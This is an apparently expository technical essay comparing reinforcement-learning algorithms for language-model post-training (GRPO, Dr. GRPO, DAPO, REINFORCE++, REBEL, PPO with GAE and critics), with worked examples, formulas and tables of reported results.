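Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning by the Chinese company DeepSeek. PPO's critic is expensive, and it is hard to train when only the last token receives a reward. GRPO replaces it with the average reward of a group of responses:

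1. Sample $G$ responses to each prompt from the current policy, and call this version $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
2. Score every response.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward, divide by the group's standard deviation, and assign the result to every token of the response:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

4. Take one or more gradient steps to increase

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\; \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{L_i}{|y_i|}, \qquad L_i = \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \Big( \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \bar\rho_{i,t} A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t} \Big).$$

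Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio of token $t$, and $\bar\rho_{i,t}$ is the same ratio clipped, as in PPO, to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. $D_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence at each token as $u - \log u - 1$, where $u$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy.

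For GRPO's first results, DeepSeek sampled 64 responses to each question and made one update per batch, so all importance ratios were 1 and clipping had no effect. The rewards came from a reward model trained on labels from checking answers, not on human preferences. The training was therefore neither RLHF in the usual sense nor training directly on verifiable rewards.

### A worked example

Suppose four responses to one prompt have rewards 2, 1, 0 and 1. For the first response, the other three average 0.67, so its RLOO advantage is 2 − 0.67 = 1.33. The mean of all four rewards is 1 and their population standard deviation is $\sqrt{(1+0+1+0)/4} = 0.71$, so its GRPO advantage is (2 − 1)/0.71 = 1.41.

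| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| RLOO advantage | 1.33 | 0 | −1.33 | 0 |
| GRPO advantage | 1.41 | 0 | −1.41 | 0 |
| RLOO, rewards × 0.01 | 0.0133 | 0 | −0.0133 | 0 |
| GRPO, rewards × 0.01 | 1.41 | 0 | −1.41 | 0 |

Multiplying the rewards by 0.01 shrinks RLOO's advantages a hundredfold but leaves GRPO's unchanged, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks along with the rewards. This division also changes the meaning of the KL coefficient $\beta$. RLOO subtracts the penalty from the reward, so $\beta$ sets how much reward must offset a given divergence, as in the objective with the closed-form optimum. GRPO applies the penalty after rescaling, so $\beta$ sets how many standard deviations of reward must offset a given divergence, and the size of a standard deviation varies between prompts.

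If all four rewards are equal, every RLOO advantage is zero. GRPO's formula gives 0/0, which programmers avoid by adding a small constant to the denominator, as *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does. GRPO's advantages are then zero too, and the group affects the policy only through the KL penalty, if there is one. Such groups are common with pass-or-fail rewards. When the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, about 43% of groups of eight are entirely correct. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, discards groups with equal rewards. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) writes DAPO's rule as a constraint that each group must contain at least one correct and one incorrect response.

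A reward model seldom gives exact ties, but GRPO also has a problem with near-ties. If three responses score 1.000 and the fourth scores 1.001, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it had scored 100. No advantage in a group of $G$ responses can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, so advantages cannot strictly "explode" when rewards are nearly equal, although Hu and colleagues warn that they do. The factor that multiplies the reward differences does grow without limit as those differences shrink, and with a learned reward, such small differences are probably noise.

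### GRPO's two biases and the proposed fixes

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, trace one bias in GRPO to the factor $1/|y_i|$, which divides by response length. If two wrong responses each have an advantage of −1, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, GRPO gives each token of the short response a weight of −0.01 and each token of the long one −0.001. Relative to the short response, the long one as a whole counts a tenth as much as it should, so the policy can reduce the penalty for a wrong response by making it longer. Among correct responses, the same factor favours shorter ones.

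Liu and colleagues suggest that the length bias partly explains why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training on verifiable rewards. Many people had taken this growth as a sign of developing reasoning ability. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Under GRPO, responses kept lengthening after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Without the two divisions, responses did not keep lengthening, and wrong responses on the test problems were much shorter, at similar accuracy.

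Long wrong responses are weak evidence of the bias on their own, since hard problems tend to produce both longer responses and more errors. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's wrong responses averaged 8,206 characters and its correct ones 4,965, a ratio of 1.65, but the ratio was already 1.67 in the base model, before any reinforcement learning. The controlled comparison between the two algorithms is much better evidence.

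The length bias is also older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's published objective does not divide by response length. They speculate that programmers carried over a habit from pretraining, where averaging over tokens is harmless because every training sequence has the same length.

GRPO's other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation. This raises the relative weight of nearly decided prompts, where almost all responses get the same reward, but contested prompts still have more weight. With rewards of 0 and 1, the average size of an advantage before the division is 0.50 for an even split and 0.22 for a 7–1 split. After it, the averages are 1.00 and 0.66, so the ratio falls from 2.3 to 1.5. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide that uses the 7–1 example, therefore overstates the effect when it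 warns that GRPO gives nearly decided prompts the most weight and contested ones very little. In the 7–1 group, the one response that differs from the other seven does receive a large advantage, of size 2.65.

For a problem that the policy solves with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the rewards in a large group is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by it means following the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$, so the objective is no longer average accuracy. The new objective puts more weight on rare successes at hard problems, which someone might want, but also on rare failures at easy ones.

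The division can affect length too. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition* (2025) reports experiments on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, so a program can check the answer. With the division, responses lengthened faster and the reward stalled after about 25 steps. Training only on the negative advantages reproduced this pattern, while training only on the positive ones resembled training without the division. In this task, therefore, the faster lengthening and the stall came from pushing down wrong responses too hard.

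Liu and colleagues' fix, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), drops the standard deviation and replaces $|y_i|$ with a constant, such as the maximum response length. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, lists the missing KL penalty as a third correction, but Liu and colleagues left it out because they saw no need for it with rule-based checks as the reward.

Dr. GRPO is almost identical to RLOO. Its advantages in the worked example are 1, 0, −1 and 0, three quarters of RLOO's. Its baseline is the group mean, which includes the response's own reward, so the unbiasedness proof does not apply directly. Including that reward scales the expected gradient to $(1 - 1/G)\,\nabla_\theta J$ without changing its direction, and a slightly larger learning rate makes up the difference.

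DAPO instead divides the sum over all tokens in the group by the group's total number of tokens, as *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) sets out. Tokens in long and short responses to the same prompt then have equal weight. Each token still has less weight in a group of long responses than in a group of short ones, so its weight now depends on the total length of the responses to its prompt rather than on the length of its own response alone. In that paper's runs on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrong responses tended to be longer than correct ones under GRPO's averaging.

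### REINFORCE++: rescaling over the whole batch

Dividing by a standard deviation has a practical use, since it keeps the size of updates steady when the scale of the rewards changes. Hu and colleagues keep this benefit by computing the standard deviation over the whole batch, typically 1,024 responses or more. In its basic form, REINFORCE++ works as follows:

1. Sample one response to each prompt.
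2. For each token, take the response's reward minus the KL penalty from that token onwards.
3. Subtract the mean of these values over the batch and divide by their standard deviation.
4. Update the policy with PPO's clipped objective, without a critic.

All prompts in a batch share the same divisor, so the division does not change their relative weights. A second version, for tasks with several responses per prompt, subtracts the group's mean and then divides by the batch's standard deviation.

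Hu and colleagues prove that GRPO's estimator is biased. They show that a response's own reward affects its group's standard deviation, which GRPO divides by. An unusually good response increases this standard deviation and so reduces its own advantage. The effect is negligible in a batch of a thousand responses. Hu and colleagues also criticise RLOO, but their proof concerns the division, which RLOO does not perform.

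The test with human preferences used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model trained on about 700,000 human comparisons. The scores are from Chat-Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Score | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |

GRPO's KL divergence rose much faster during training, which Hu and colleagues interpret as exploitation of the reward model. But its final score was no worse, so the benchmark does not show that the extra divergence did harm. The result suggests that general RLHF does not need several responses per prompt.

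One test with verifiable rewards used just 30 competition problems for training. GRPO scored 95% on those problems and 0% on the next year's competition, while REINFORCE++ scored 71% and 2.5%. With 16 attempts at each new problem, REINFORCE++ scored 40% and GRPO 0.4%. Differences were smaller in more ordinary conditions. On five competition benchmarks where the model could run Python code, REINFORCE++ with a group baseline averaged 24.1%, GRPO 22.6% and PPO 21.9%. The group-baseline version also used a different KL estimator, so its gain may not come from batch-level rescaling alone. Hu and colleagues also cite ScaleRL, a much larger comparison by another team, which found batch-level rescaling only "slightly superior".

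The KL estimator changes because GRPO's $u - \log u - 1$ has the right average value but the wrong gradient, and training uses the gradient. Hu and colleagues show that, for samples from the policy, this gradient is the one for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, with the two distributions reversed. Half the squared log-ratio, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2$, gives the intended gradient.

### Fitting log-ratios to rewards

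A separate family of methods turns policy optimisation into least-squares regression. It starts from the closed-form optimum of the KL-penalised objective, but with the latest policy $\pi_t$ as the reference model. Taking logarithms of $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$ gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x).$$

A policy that satisfies this equation for every response is optimal. One could therefore train the policy to make the two sides equal, but $Z(x)$ is infeasible to compute.

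Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, cancel it as DPO does, by subtracting the equation for one response, $y'$, from the equation for another response, $y$, to the same prompt. Each round of REBEL samples pairs of responses, scores them, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\bigg(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)} - \big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)\bigg)^2.$$

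The result becomes $\pi_t$ for the next round. The first response of each pair comes from $\pi_t$, and the second may come from $\pi_t$ or a fixed dataset.

When both responses come from $\pi_t$, REBEL's first gradient step points in the same direction as that of RLOO with two responses. Both log-ratios start at zero, so the step is proportional to $(r - r')\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big)$. The methods differ on later steps with the same batch. With rewards 2 and 0 and $\beta = 1$, REBEL increases the probability of the better response relative to the worse one until their ratio has grown by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. The gradient from this pair is zero at that point and reverses beyond it. With $\beta = 10$, the target is a factor of only 1.22. This stopping point is built into the loss, and REBEL needs neither clipping nor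 importance ratios.

Gao and colleagues tested REBEL on language models with learned rewards. It outperformed PPO, DPO, REINFORCE and RLOO at training models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts.

The Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, use a version that needs no pairs. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give its objective as

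$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\bigg(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \big(r(x,y) - b(x)\big)\bigg)^2,$$

where $b(x)$ stands in for $\beta \log Z(x)$. Kimi K2 uses the mean reward of the sampled responses, which makes the first gradient step proportional to the familiar reward minus group mean. The mean is always too low unless all rewards are equal. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, it is 0.50, while $\beta \log Z$ is 0.77 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.52 at $\beta = 10$. Huang and colleagues show that the error acts as an additional pull towards $\pi_t$, and that a larger $\beta$ reduces the resulting bias, at the cost of smaller steps and more rounds.

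The alternative is to estimate the correct baseline from $G$ sampled responses as $\beta \log\big(\tfrac{1}{G}\sum_j e^{r_j/\beta}\big)$. This estimate is also biased, but the bias shrinks as $G$ grows. REBEL avoids the problem by using pairs of responses. Huang and colleagues compare the methods mathematically, which does not establish which version trains better language models in practice. Their convergence guarantees cover simplified versions of these methods, and assume that training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features and that the reward is a linear function of the same features.

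## What does PPO add, and does RLHF need it?

REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO give every token of a response the same advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017, uses a critic to compute a separate advantage for each token. It also clips the importance ratios so that it can take several gradient steps on one batch. PPO was the default algorithm for RLHF for some years. Researchers still disagree about how much of it is needed to train language models.

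### One round of PPO

1. The current policy, called $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the rest of the round, generates a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. Each token $t$ receives a reward $r_t$, which consists of its share of the KL penalty and, for the last token, the reward model's score.
3. The critic reads the prompt and the tokens before token $t$, and predicts the total reward still to come, $V_t$. After the last token, the prediction is zero.
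4. Generalised advantage estimation combines the rewards and predictions into an advantage $A_t$ for each token.
5. The algorithm splits the batch into smaller ones and takes a gradient step on each, often going through the whole batch more than once. The policy follows the clipped objective below, and the critic learns to reduce the squared error of its predictions.

PPO then discards the responses and samples new ones. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that PPO can require four models in memory: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference model. If each has 7 billion parameters, the total is 28 billion. The policy and critic also need memory for gradients and optimiser state because both are being trained.

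### Generalised advantage estimation

Schulman and others introduced generalised advantage estimation (GAE) in 2015. It starts from the change in outlook at each token, here without discounting:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t.$$

If the critic expected a total of 0.5 before a token and 0.7 after it, the token seems to have improved the response by 0.2. The advantage adds up this change and all later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, at each step:

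$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

Suppose a three-token response earns a reward of 1 at the end, with no KL penalty, and the critic's value estimates before the three tokens are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the token | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Advantage, $\lambda = 0$ | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.60 |
| Advantage, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
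| Advantage, $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

At $\lambda = 0$, the update makes the second token less likely, because the critic's prediction fell after it. At $\lambda = 1$, the changes add up to the actual return minus $V_t$, and the update makes the same token more likely because the response ended well. If the critic is right, the second token was a mistake that later tokens made up for, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the better update. If the critic is wrong, $\lambda = 0$ makes a good token less likely.

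Bootstrapping means using predictions in place of later rewards. It reduces noise, because the advantage depends less on which tokens the policy sampled later, but it adds bias whenever the predictions are wrong. At $\lambda = 1$ there is no bootstrapping and the critic is only a baseline, so its errors can add noise to the gradient but cannot bias it.

### The clipped objective

With $\rho_t$ and $\bar\rho_t$ for a token's importance ratio before and after clipping, as in GRPO, the policy maximises

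$$J_{\text{PPO}} = \mathbb{E} \sum_{t} \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \bar\rho_t A_t\big).$$

If PPO clips the probability ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, a token sampled with probability 0.10 stops contributing a gradient once its probability rises above 0.12 if its advantage is positive, or falls below 0.08 if its advantage is negative. PPO takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped objectives, which keeps the gradient when the policy has moved the wrong way. For example, if the token has a positive advantage but its probability has fallen to 0.07, the gradient still raises it.

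### Parts made for robots and games

Reinforcement learning researchers developed these parts on simulated robots and video games. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traces the usual setting of $\lambda = 0.95$ to the MuJoCo physics simulator and Atari games. Rewards in those tasks accumulate over an episode, so returns vary widely, and some bootstrapping from a critic makes the gradient less noisy.

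Clipping addresses a different problem by limiting oversized policy updates. A robot's policy usually starts from random weights, and one oversized update can make the robot fall over in every episode of the next batch, leaving little to learn from. Taking repeated steps on the same batch saves simulation time but makes such updates more likely.

RLHF starts from a model that already writes sensible text, and each response gets one score at the end. Ahmadian and colleagues therefore suspected that most of PPO's components were unnecessary for RLHF, and removed them one by one.

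### Taking PPO apart

The experiments trained Pythia-6.9B on two datasets of human preferences: TL;DR (Reddit posts to summarise) and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH). They trained Llama-7B on HH only.

In the first test, PPO trained Llama on HH with $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with every increase in $\lambda$, so bootstrapping seemed to hurt more than it helped. The second test switched off clipping, which had affected less than 5% of the loss on average. This did not reduce performance, and removing the importance ratio as well improved it slightly, if anything.

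The clipping result depends on how many gradient steps the team took per batch. They took only two, so clipping could act only on the second. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that a basic policy gradient gave the most stable training on complex problem-solving when updates were on-policy. Clipping became essential once the team split each batch for several updates.

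Setting $\lambda = 1$ and removing clipping and the probability ratio turns PPO into what Ahmadian and colleagues call the vanilla policy gradient, which still treats tokens as actions and uses a critic as the baseline. They compared it with PPO and with methods that treat the whole response as one action. GPT-4 judged the models' responses to 1,000 test prompts against the reference summaries in TL;DR and the labellers' preferred responses in HH. The table gives the percentage of wins, and its last column gives the average length of the Llama models' responses.

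| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama | Tokens, HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 104.4 |

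RLOO with four responses per prompt beats PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points, but several changes contribute to these gaps. Switching from PPO to the vanilla policy gradient accounts for 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points. Replacing the critic and token-level actions with REINFORCE adds only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0. RLOO adds the remaining 7.2, 5.8 and 8.8, but it also draws more responses per prompt, which PPO could have done too. The paper's discussion of sampling budgets implies that RLOO therefore trained on more responses at each step.

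The comparison between REINFORCE and the vanilla policy gradient is the strongest evidence against using a critic. A critic that predicts well should reduce noise much more than REINFORCE's moving-average baseline, yet the model trained with a critic did no better.

### Why a simple estimator might be enough

Ahmadian and colleagues attribute their results to the policy's starting point. Llama has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, but after supervised fine-tuning, it assigns about 60% of the probability to a single token and over 90% to the top 16 once the first token of a response has been generated. They argue that this concentration keeps the variance of the gradient low, so reducing it further is not worth the added bias.

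Token probabilities are indeed concentrated, but this has only a modest direct effect on variance. The gradient of a sampled token's log-probability with respect to the model's logits (the numbers that the softmax turns into probabilities) has an average squared length of $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. For a uniform choice among 32,000 tokens, this is almost exactly 1. If the top token has an average probability of 0.6, it is between 0.40 and 0.64. Concentration therefore reduces this source of noise by a factor of about 2, far less than the vocabulary size might suggest.

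Pretraining probably helps more by making good responses common enough to sample. A single bounded reward per response also keeps the variance down.

### Was PPO a sound baseline?

On HH with Llama, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens. Asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model answered in one sentence that it can cause muscle soreness or injury. The RLOO model added an explanation and advice to stretch gradually. GPT-4 was told to choose the more helpful response, so PPO must have lost many comparisons because its answers were short.

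The judge's preference for detail doesn't fully explain PPO's weaker result, because PPO also scored lower than the vanilla policy gradient on the reward model that both were trained to maximise. On HH, every other method in the table had a win rate about 15 to 23 points higher with Llama than with Pythia, while PPO's was only 2.8 points higher. Something probably went wrong in the PPO run with Llama, and if so, the comparison exaggerates the advantage of simpler methods.

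The team tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, which is a similar effort. But PPO has more settings to tune, including $\lambda$ and the critic's learning rate and initial weights. The paper does not report $\lambda$ or the critic's initial weights for the PPO row in the table.

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance found one way PPO can shorten responses. RLHF teams often start the critic as a copy of the reward model, as InstructGPT's developers did. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores, so as a critic it predicts higher rewards as the response grows, even when the text is not improving. GAE credits each token with the increase at that token plus the increases that follow, so early tokens get the largest advantages. In their experiments, responses rapidly became shorter and accuracy fell.

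This mechanism could explain the 16.5-token responses, but nobody has tested this. Starting from the reward model does not always make a run fail, since InstructGPT did so and labellers liked its responses.

There is also weak evidence for bootstrapping from human preference data. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, trained Pythia-1B on TL;DR and HH with PPO and with their own method, KLQ. KLQ has no separate policy objective. It fits the quantity

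$$Q_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + V_t$$

to estimates of the reward to come, which makes it a token-level relative of the regression methods in the previous section. KLQ and PPO reached similar rewards. Initial tests of $\lambda$ suggested that KLQ benefits from bootstrapping with one response per prompt, contrary to what Ahmadian and colleagues found for PPO. The runs were short, at about five hours each on four GPUs, and Brown and colleagues call the experiments preliminary.

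### Repairing the critic for long reasoning

The strongest case for using a critic comes from training on verifiable rewards, where responses can run to thousands of tokens. Yuan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They made two changes to PPO and called the result Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO).

Before changing the policy, VC-PPO trains the critic on responses from the fixed initial policy until it predicts their rewards well. Ordinary PPO uses the same $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages and the critic's training targets. At $\lambda = 0.95$, almost none of the final reward reaches the early tokens of a long response directly, so the critic learns mostly from its own predictions. VC-PPO also trains the critic with $\lambda = 1$, which lets it learn directly from the final reward, and keeps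 a lower value for the policy.

These are the scores on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, with a context limit of 8,000 tokens:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO, policy $\lambda = 0.9$ | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO, policy $\lambda = 0.95$ | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO, policy $\lambda = 0.99$ | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO, policy $\lambda = 1$ | 29.4 |

With a well-trained critic, using some bootstrapping scored 12 points higher than using none, the opposite of the result on human preferences. The experiments differ in reward, response length and model, but the separate $\lambda$ for the critic may also have contributed to the opposite results. If Ahmadian and colleagues used ordinary PPO, lowering $\lambda$ also worsened the critic's training targets, so a badly trained critic may have caused part of the harm they attributed to bootstrapping.

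A critic adds no bias to the policy gradient when it is only a baseline. With $\lambda$ below 1, its predictions also replace later rewards, and wrong predictions bias the gradient, as the collapse of Yuan and colleagues' PPO run illustrates. Their claim that any critic can be used in the policy gradient without adding bias is therefore too strong.

An overlapping ByteDance team, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, added five more changes. One adapts the policy's $\lambda$ to the response's length $T$:

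$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha T}.$$

VAPO sets $\lambda$ closer to 1 for longer responses, so the final reward still reaches early tokens. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\lambda$ is 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. VAPO scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 5 for ordinary PPO and a previously reported 50 for DAPO, which has no critic. VAPO scored 11 without training the critic in advance, and 33 when the policy and critic used the same $\lambda$.

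These results show that a PPO baseline can fail badly for reasons unrelated to critics in general. They are weaker evidence on whether a good critic is better than no critic. Unlike DAPO, VAPO also trains the policy to imitate its own correct responses. Without that addition it scored 54, which is 4 points above DAPO, or about one problem on a 30-problem test.

Zheng and colleagues on the Qwen team remain sceptical of critics, writing that they found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to devise general and scalable ways to obtain reliable ones. The team is experienced, but it gives this judgement as its reason for leaving critics out of the study, so the paper does not test it.

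### When a critic helps

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison, though only with verifiable rewards and control tasks. It reports more than 1,200 runs of PPO and GRPO, including 96 with language models. Both methods started from the same policy, maximised the same policy objective, and used the same number of responses and updates, so the main difference was how they computed advantages.

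They expected the answer to depend on batch size, because averaging over more responses reduces noise but leaves bias untouched. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between an estimator's average gradient and the true one, so that $c = 1$ means no error in direction. Let $\nu$ be the noise of one response relative to the size of the average gradient. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine is approximately

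$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 responses, PPO's cosine is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.30. The two are equal at 1,500 responses. By 10,000, PPO's has levelled off at 0.80, while GRPO's has reached 0.95. Measurements on a simulated running robot fitted the formula closely.

The language models showed a similar pattern. Wei and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and a 4-billion-parameter one to complete tasks by typing terminal commands. PPO used VAPO's length-adapted $\lambda$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the first token of a long response receives about 14% of the final reward directly, and with $\alpha = 1.5$ it receives about 51%. The table gives average test scores.

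| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO outperforms GRPO with small batches and matches it with large ones. With much heavier bootstrapping ($\alpha = 0.1$), PPO scored 2 points below GRPO on mathematics at 1,024 responses per update. On the control tasks, PPO did as well with $\lambda = 1$ as with $\alpha = 1.5$, so the critic helped there mostly as a baseline.

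A critic can save computation when each response takes a lot of it to generate. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The PPO estimate excludes about 50 GPU-hours spent training the critic in advance, which all the PPO runs shared, but PPO still used far less computation with those hours included. But with 2,048 responses, GRPO matched PPO using 18–29% less computation.

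The critics could see reference answers or the tests that graded the task, which is an unusual advantage. Removing this information changed validation accuracy on mathematics by at most 0.9 points. The terminal results come from one training run per setting, so small differences there are weak evidence.

Ahmadian and colleagues sampled batches of 512 responses for Pythia and 2,048 for Llama. On mathematics, PPO's lead had mostly or entirely disappeared at such sizes. HH responses are much shorter than mathematical solutions, which should make the critic even less useful. If the pattern carries over to human preferences, PPO and simpler methods should tie. A tie would be consistent with dropping the critic from ordinary RLHF, but it would not explain PPO's 20-point deficit.

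### Do critics learn what PPO needs?

The main argument for a critic is that it can identify which tokens helped. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that PPO's critics often distinguish good responses from bad ones but miss changes in value within a response, a failure it calls value flattening. In the three-token example, a flattened critic would predict roughly the same reward before every token. Its predictions could still serve as a useful baseline, but they would not show that the second token was a mistake.

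Several teams are trying to build better critics. *Start Classifying* (2026) trains the critic by classification instead of regression. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) uses generative critics and reports that methods with critics learn more from each sample than methods without them. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) gives the critic other responses to the same problem as input, along with their rewards, which RLOO and GRPO use for their baselines. The paper reports better results than training without such a critic.

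A better critic helps less when responses are short and take little compute to sample. For single-turn RLHF with batches of several hundred responses or more, the evidence favours starting without a critic. The case for one is stronger when each response takes many steps or needs expensive tools, because larger batches then require more resources. Reward models that score individual tokens can also assign credit more finely.

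### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test on human preferences would give every method the same starting policy, reward model, prompts and KL penalty. It would also fix the total number of responses per update, so RLOO with four responses per prompt would use a quarter as many prompts per update as a method with one. Every method would use the same clipping rule, number of gradient steps per batch and way of averaging over tokens, and would have the same tuning budget.

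PPO's critic would need to be trained before the policy is updated, using its own $\lambda$. Including PPO with $\lambda = 1$ would separate the critic's value as a baseline from the effect of bootstrapping. The test would have to cover several batch sizes, since a result at one size can reverse at another, and include the critic's training in PPO's compute. It would also compare responses of similar length at similar KL divergence from the reference model, so that a method could not score higher merely by writing more or by moving further from that model.

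## Why do small policy updates make online training practical?

Online training alternates between generating responses and learning from them, and generating is often the slow part. A language model produces one token at a time, and a batch is complete only when its longest response is. Adding machines lets the policy generate more responses at once but doesn't make any single response finish sooner. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that vLLM, a program built for generating text, ran a 7-billion-parameter model 12 times faster than the most popular training library did. Developers therefore generate and train with separate programs, often on separate machines. On the simplest schedule, each group of machines sits idle while the other works.

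There are two common ways to waste less time. One is to sample a large batch and take several gradient steps on it. The other is asynchronous training, in which generation continues while the trainer updates the policy. Lambert notes that asynchrony also makes it easier to spread a run over several datacentres, because the trainer can send out new weights less often. In both cases, most updates use responses that an earlier policy generated. These responses are still useful if the policy has not moved far since, so small updates make the time savings possible.

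### Why old samples can mislead

Suppose a model writes two-sentence replies to complaints. A reply earns a reward of 1 if exactly one sentence contains an apology, and 0 otherwise. The old policy apologises in each sentence with probability 0.2, so most of its replies contain no apology, and training on its samples makes apologies more likely. The table compares the true average reward of several new policies with the standard estimate from the old policy's samples.

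| Probability of an apology in each sentence | Estimate from old samples | True average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (old policy) | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.16 | 0.18 |

The estimate is nearly right for a small change, but for a large one it exceeds 1, the most any reply can earn. It accounts for the new policy's choice in each sentence, but the value of the second sentence is calculated as if the old policy, which rarely apologised, had written the first. The new policy nearly always apologises in the first sentence, and a second apology spoils the reply.

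Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2015, two years before PPO, turns this into a rule for choosing updates. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EPIC*, set out the argument and adapt it to language models. Let $\bar R(\pi)$ be a policy's expected reward, and let $A_t$ be the advantage of token $t$ under the old policy: how much the token changes the expected reward if the old policy writes the rest. Then

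$$\bar R(\pi) - \bar R(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi} \sum_t A_t.$$
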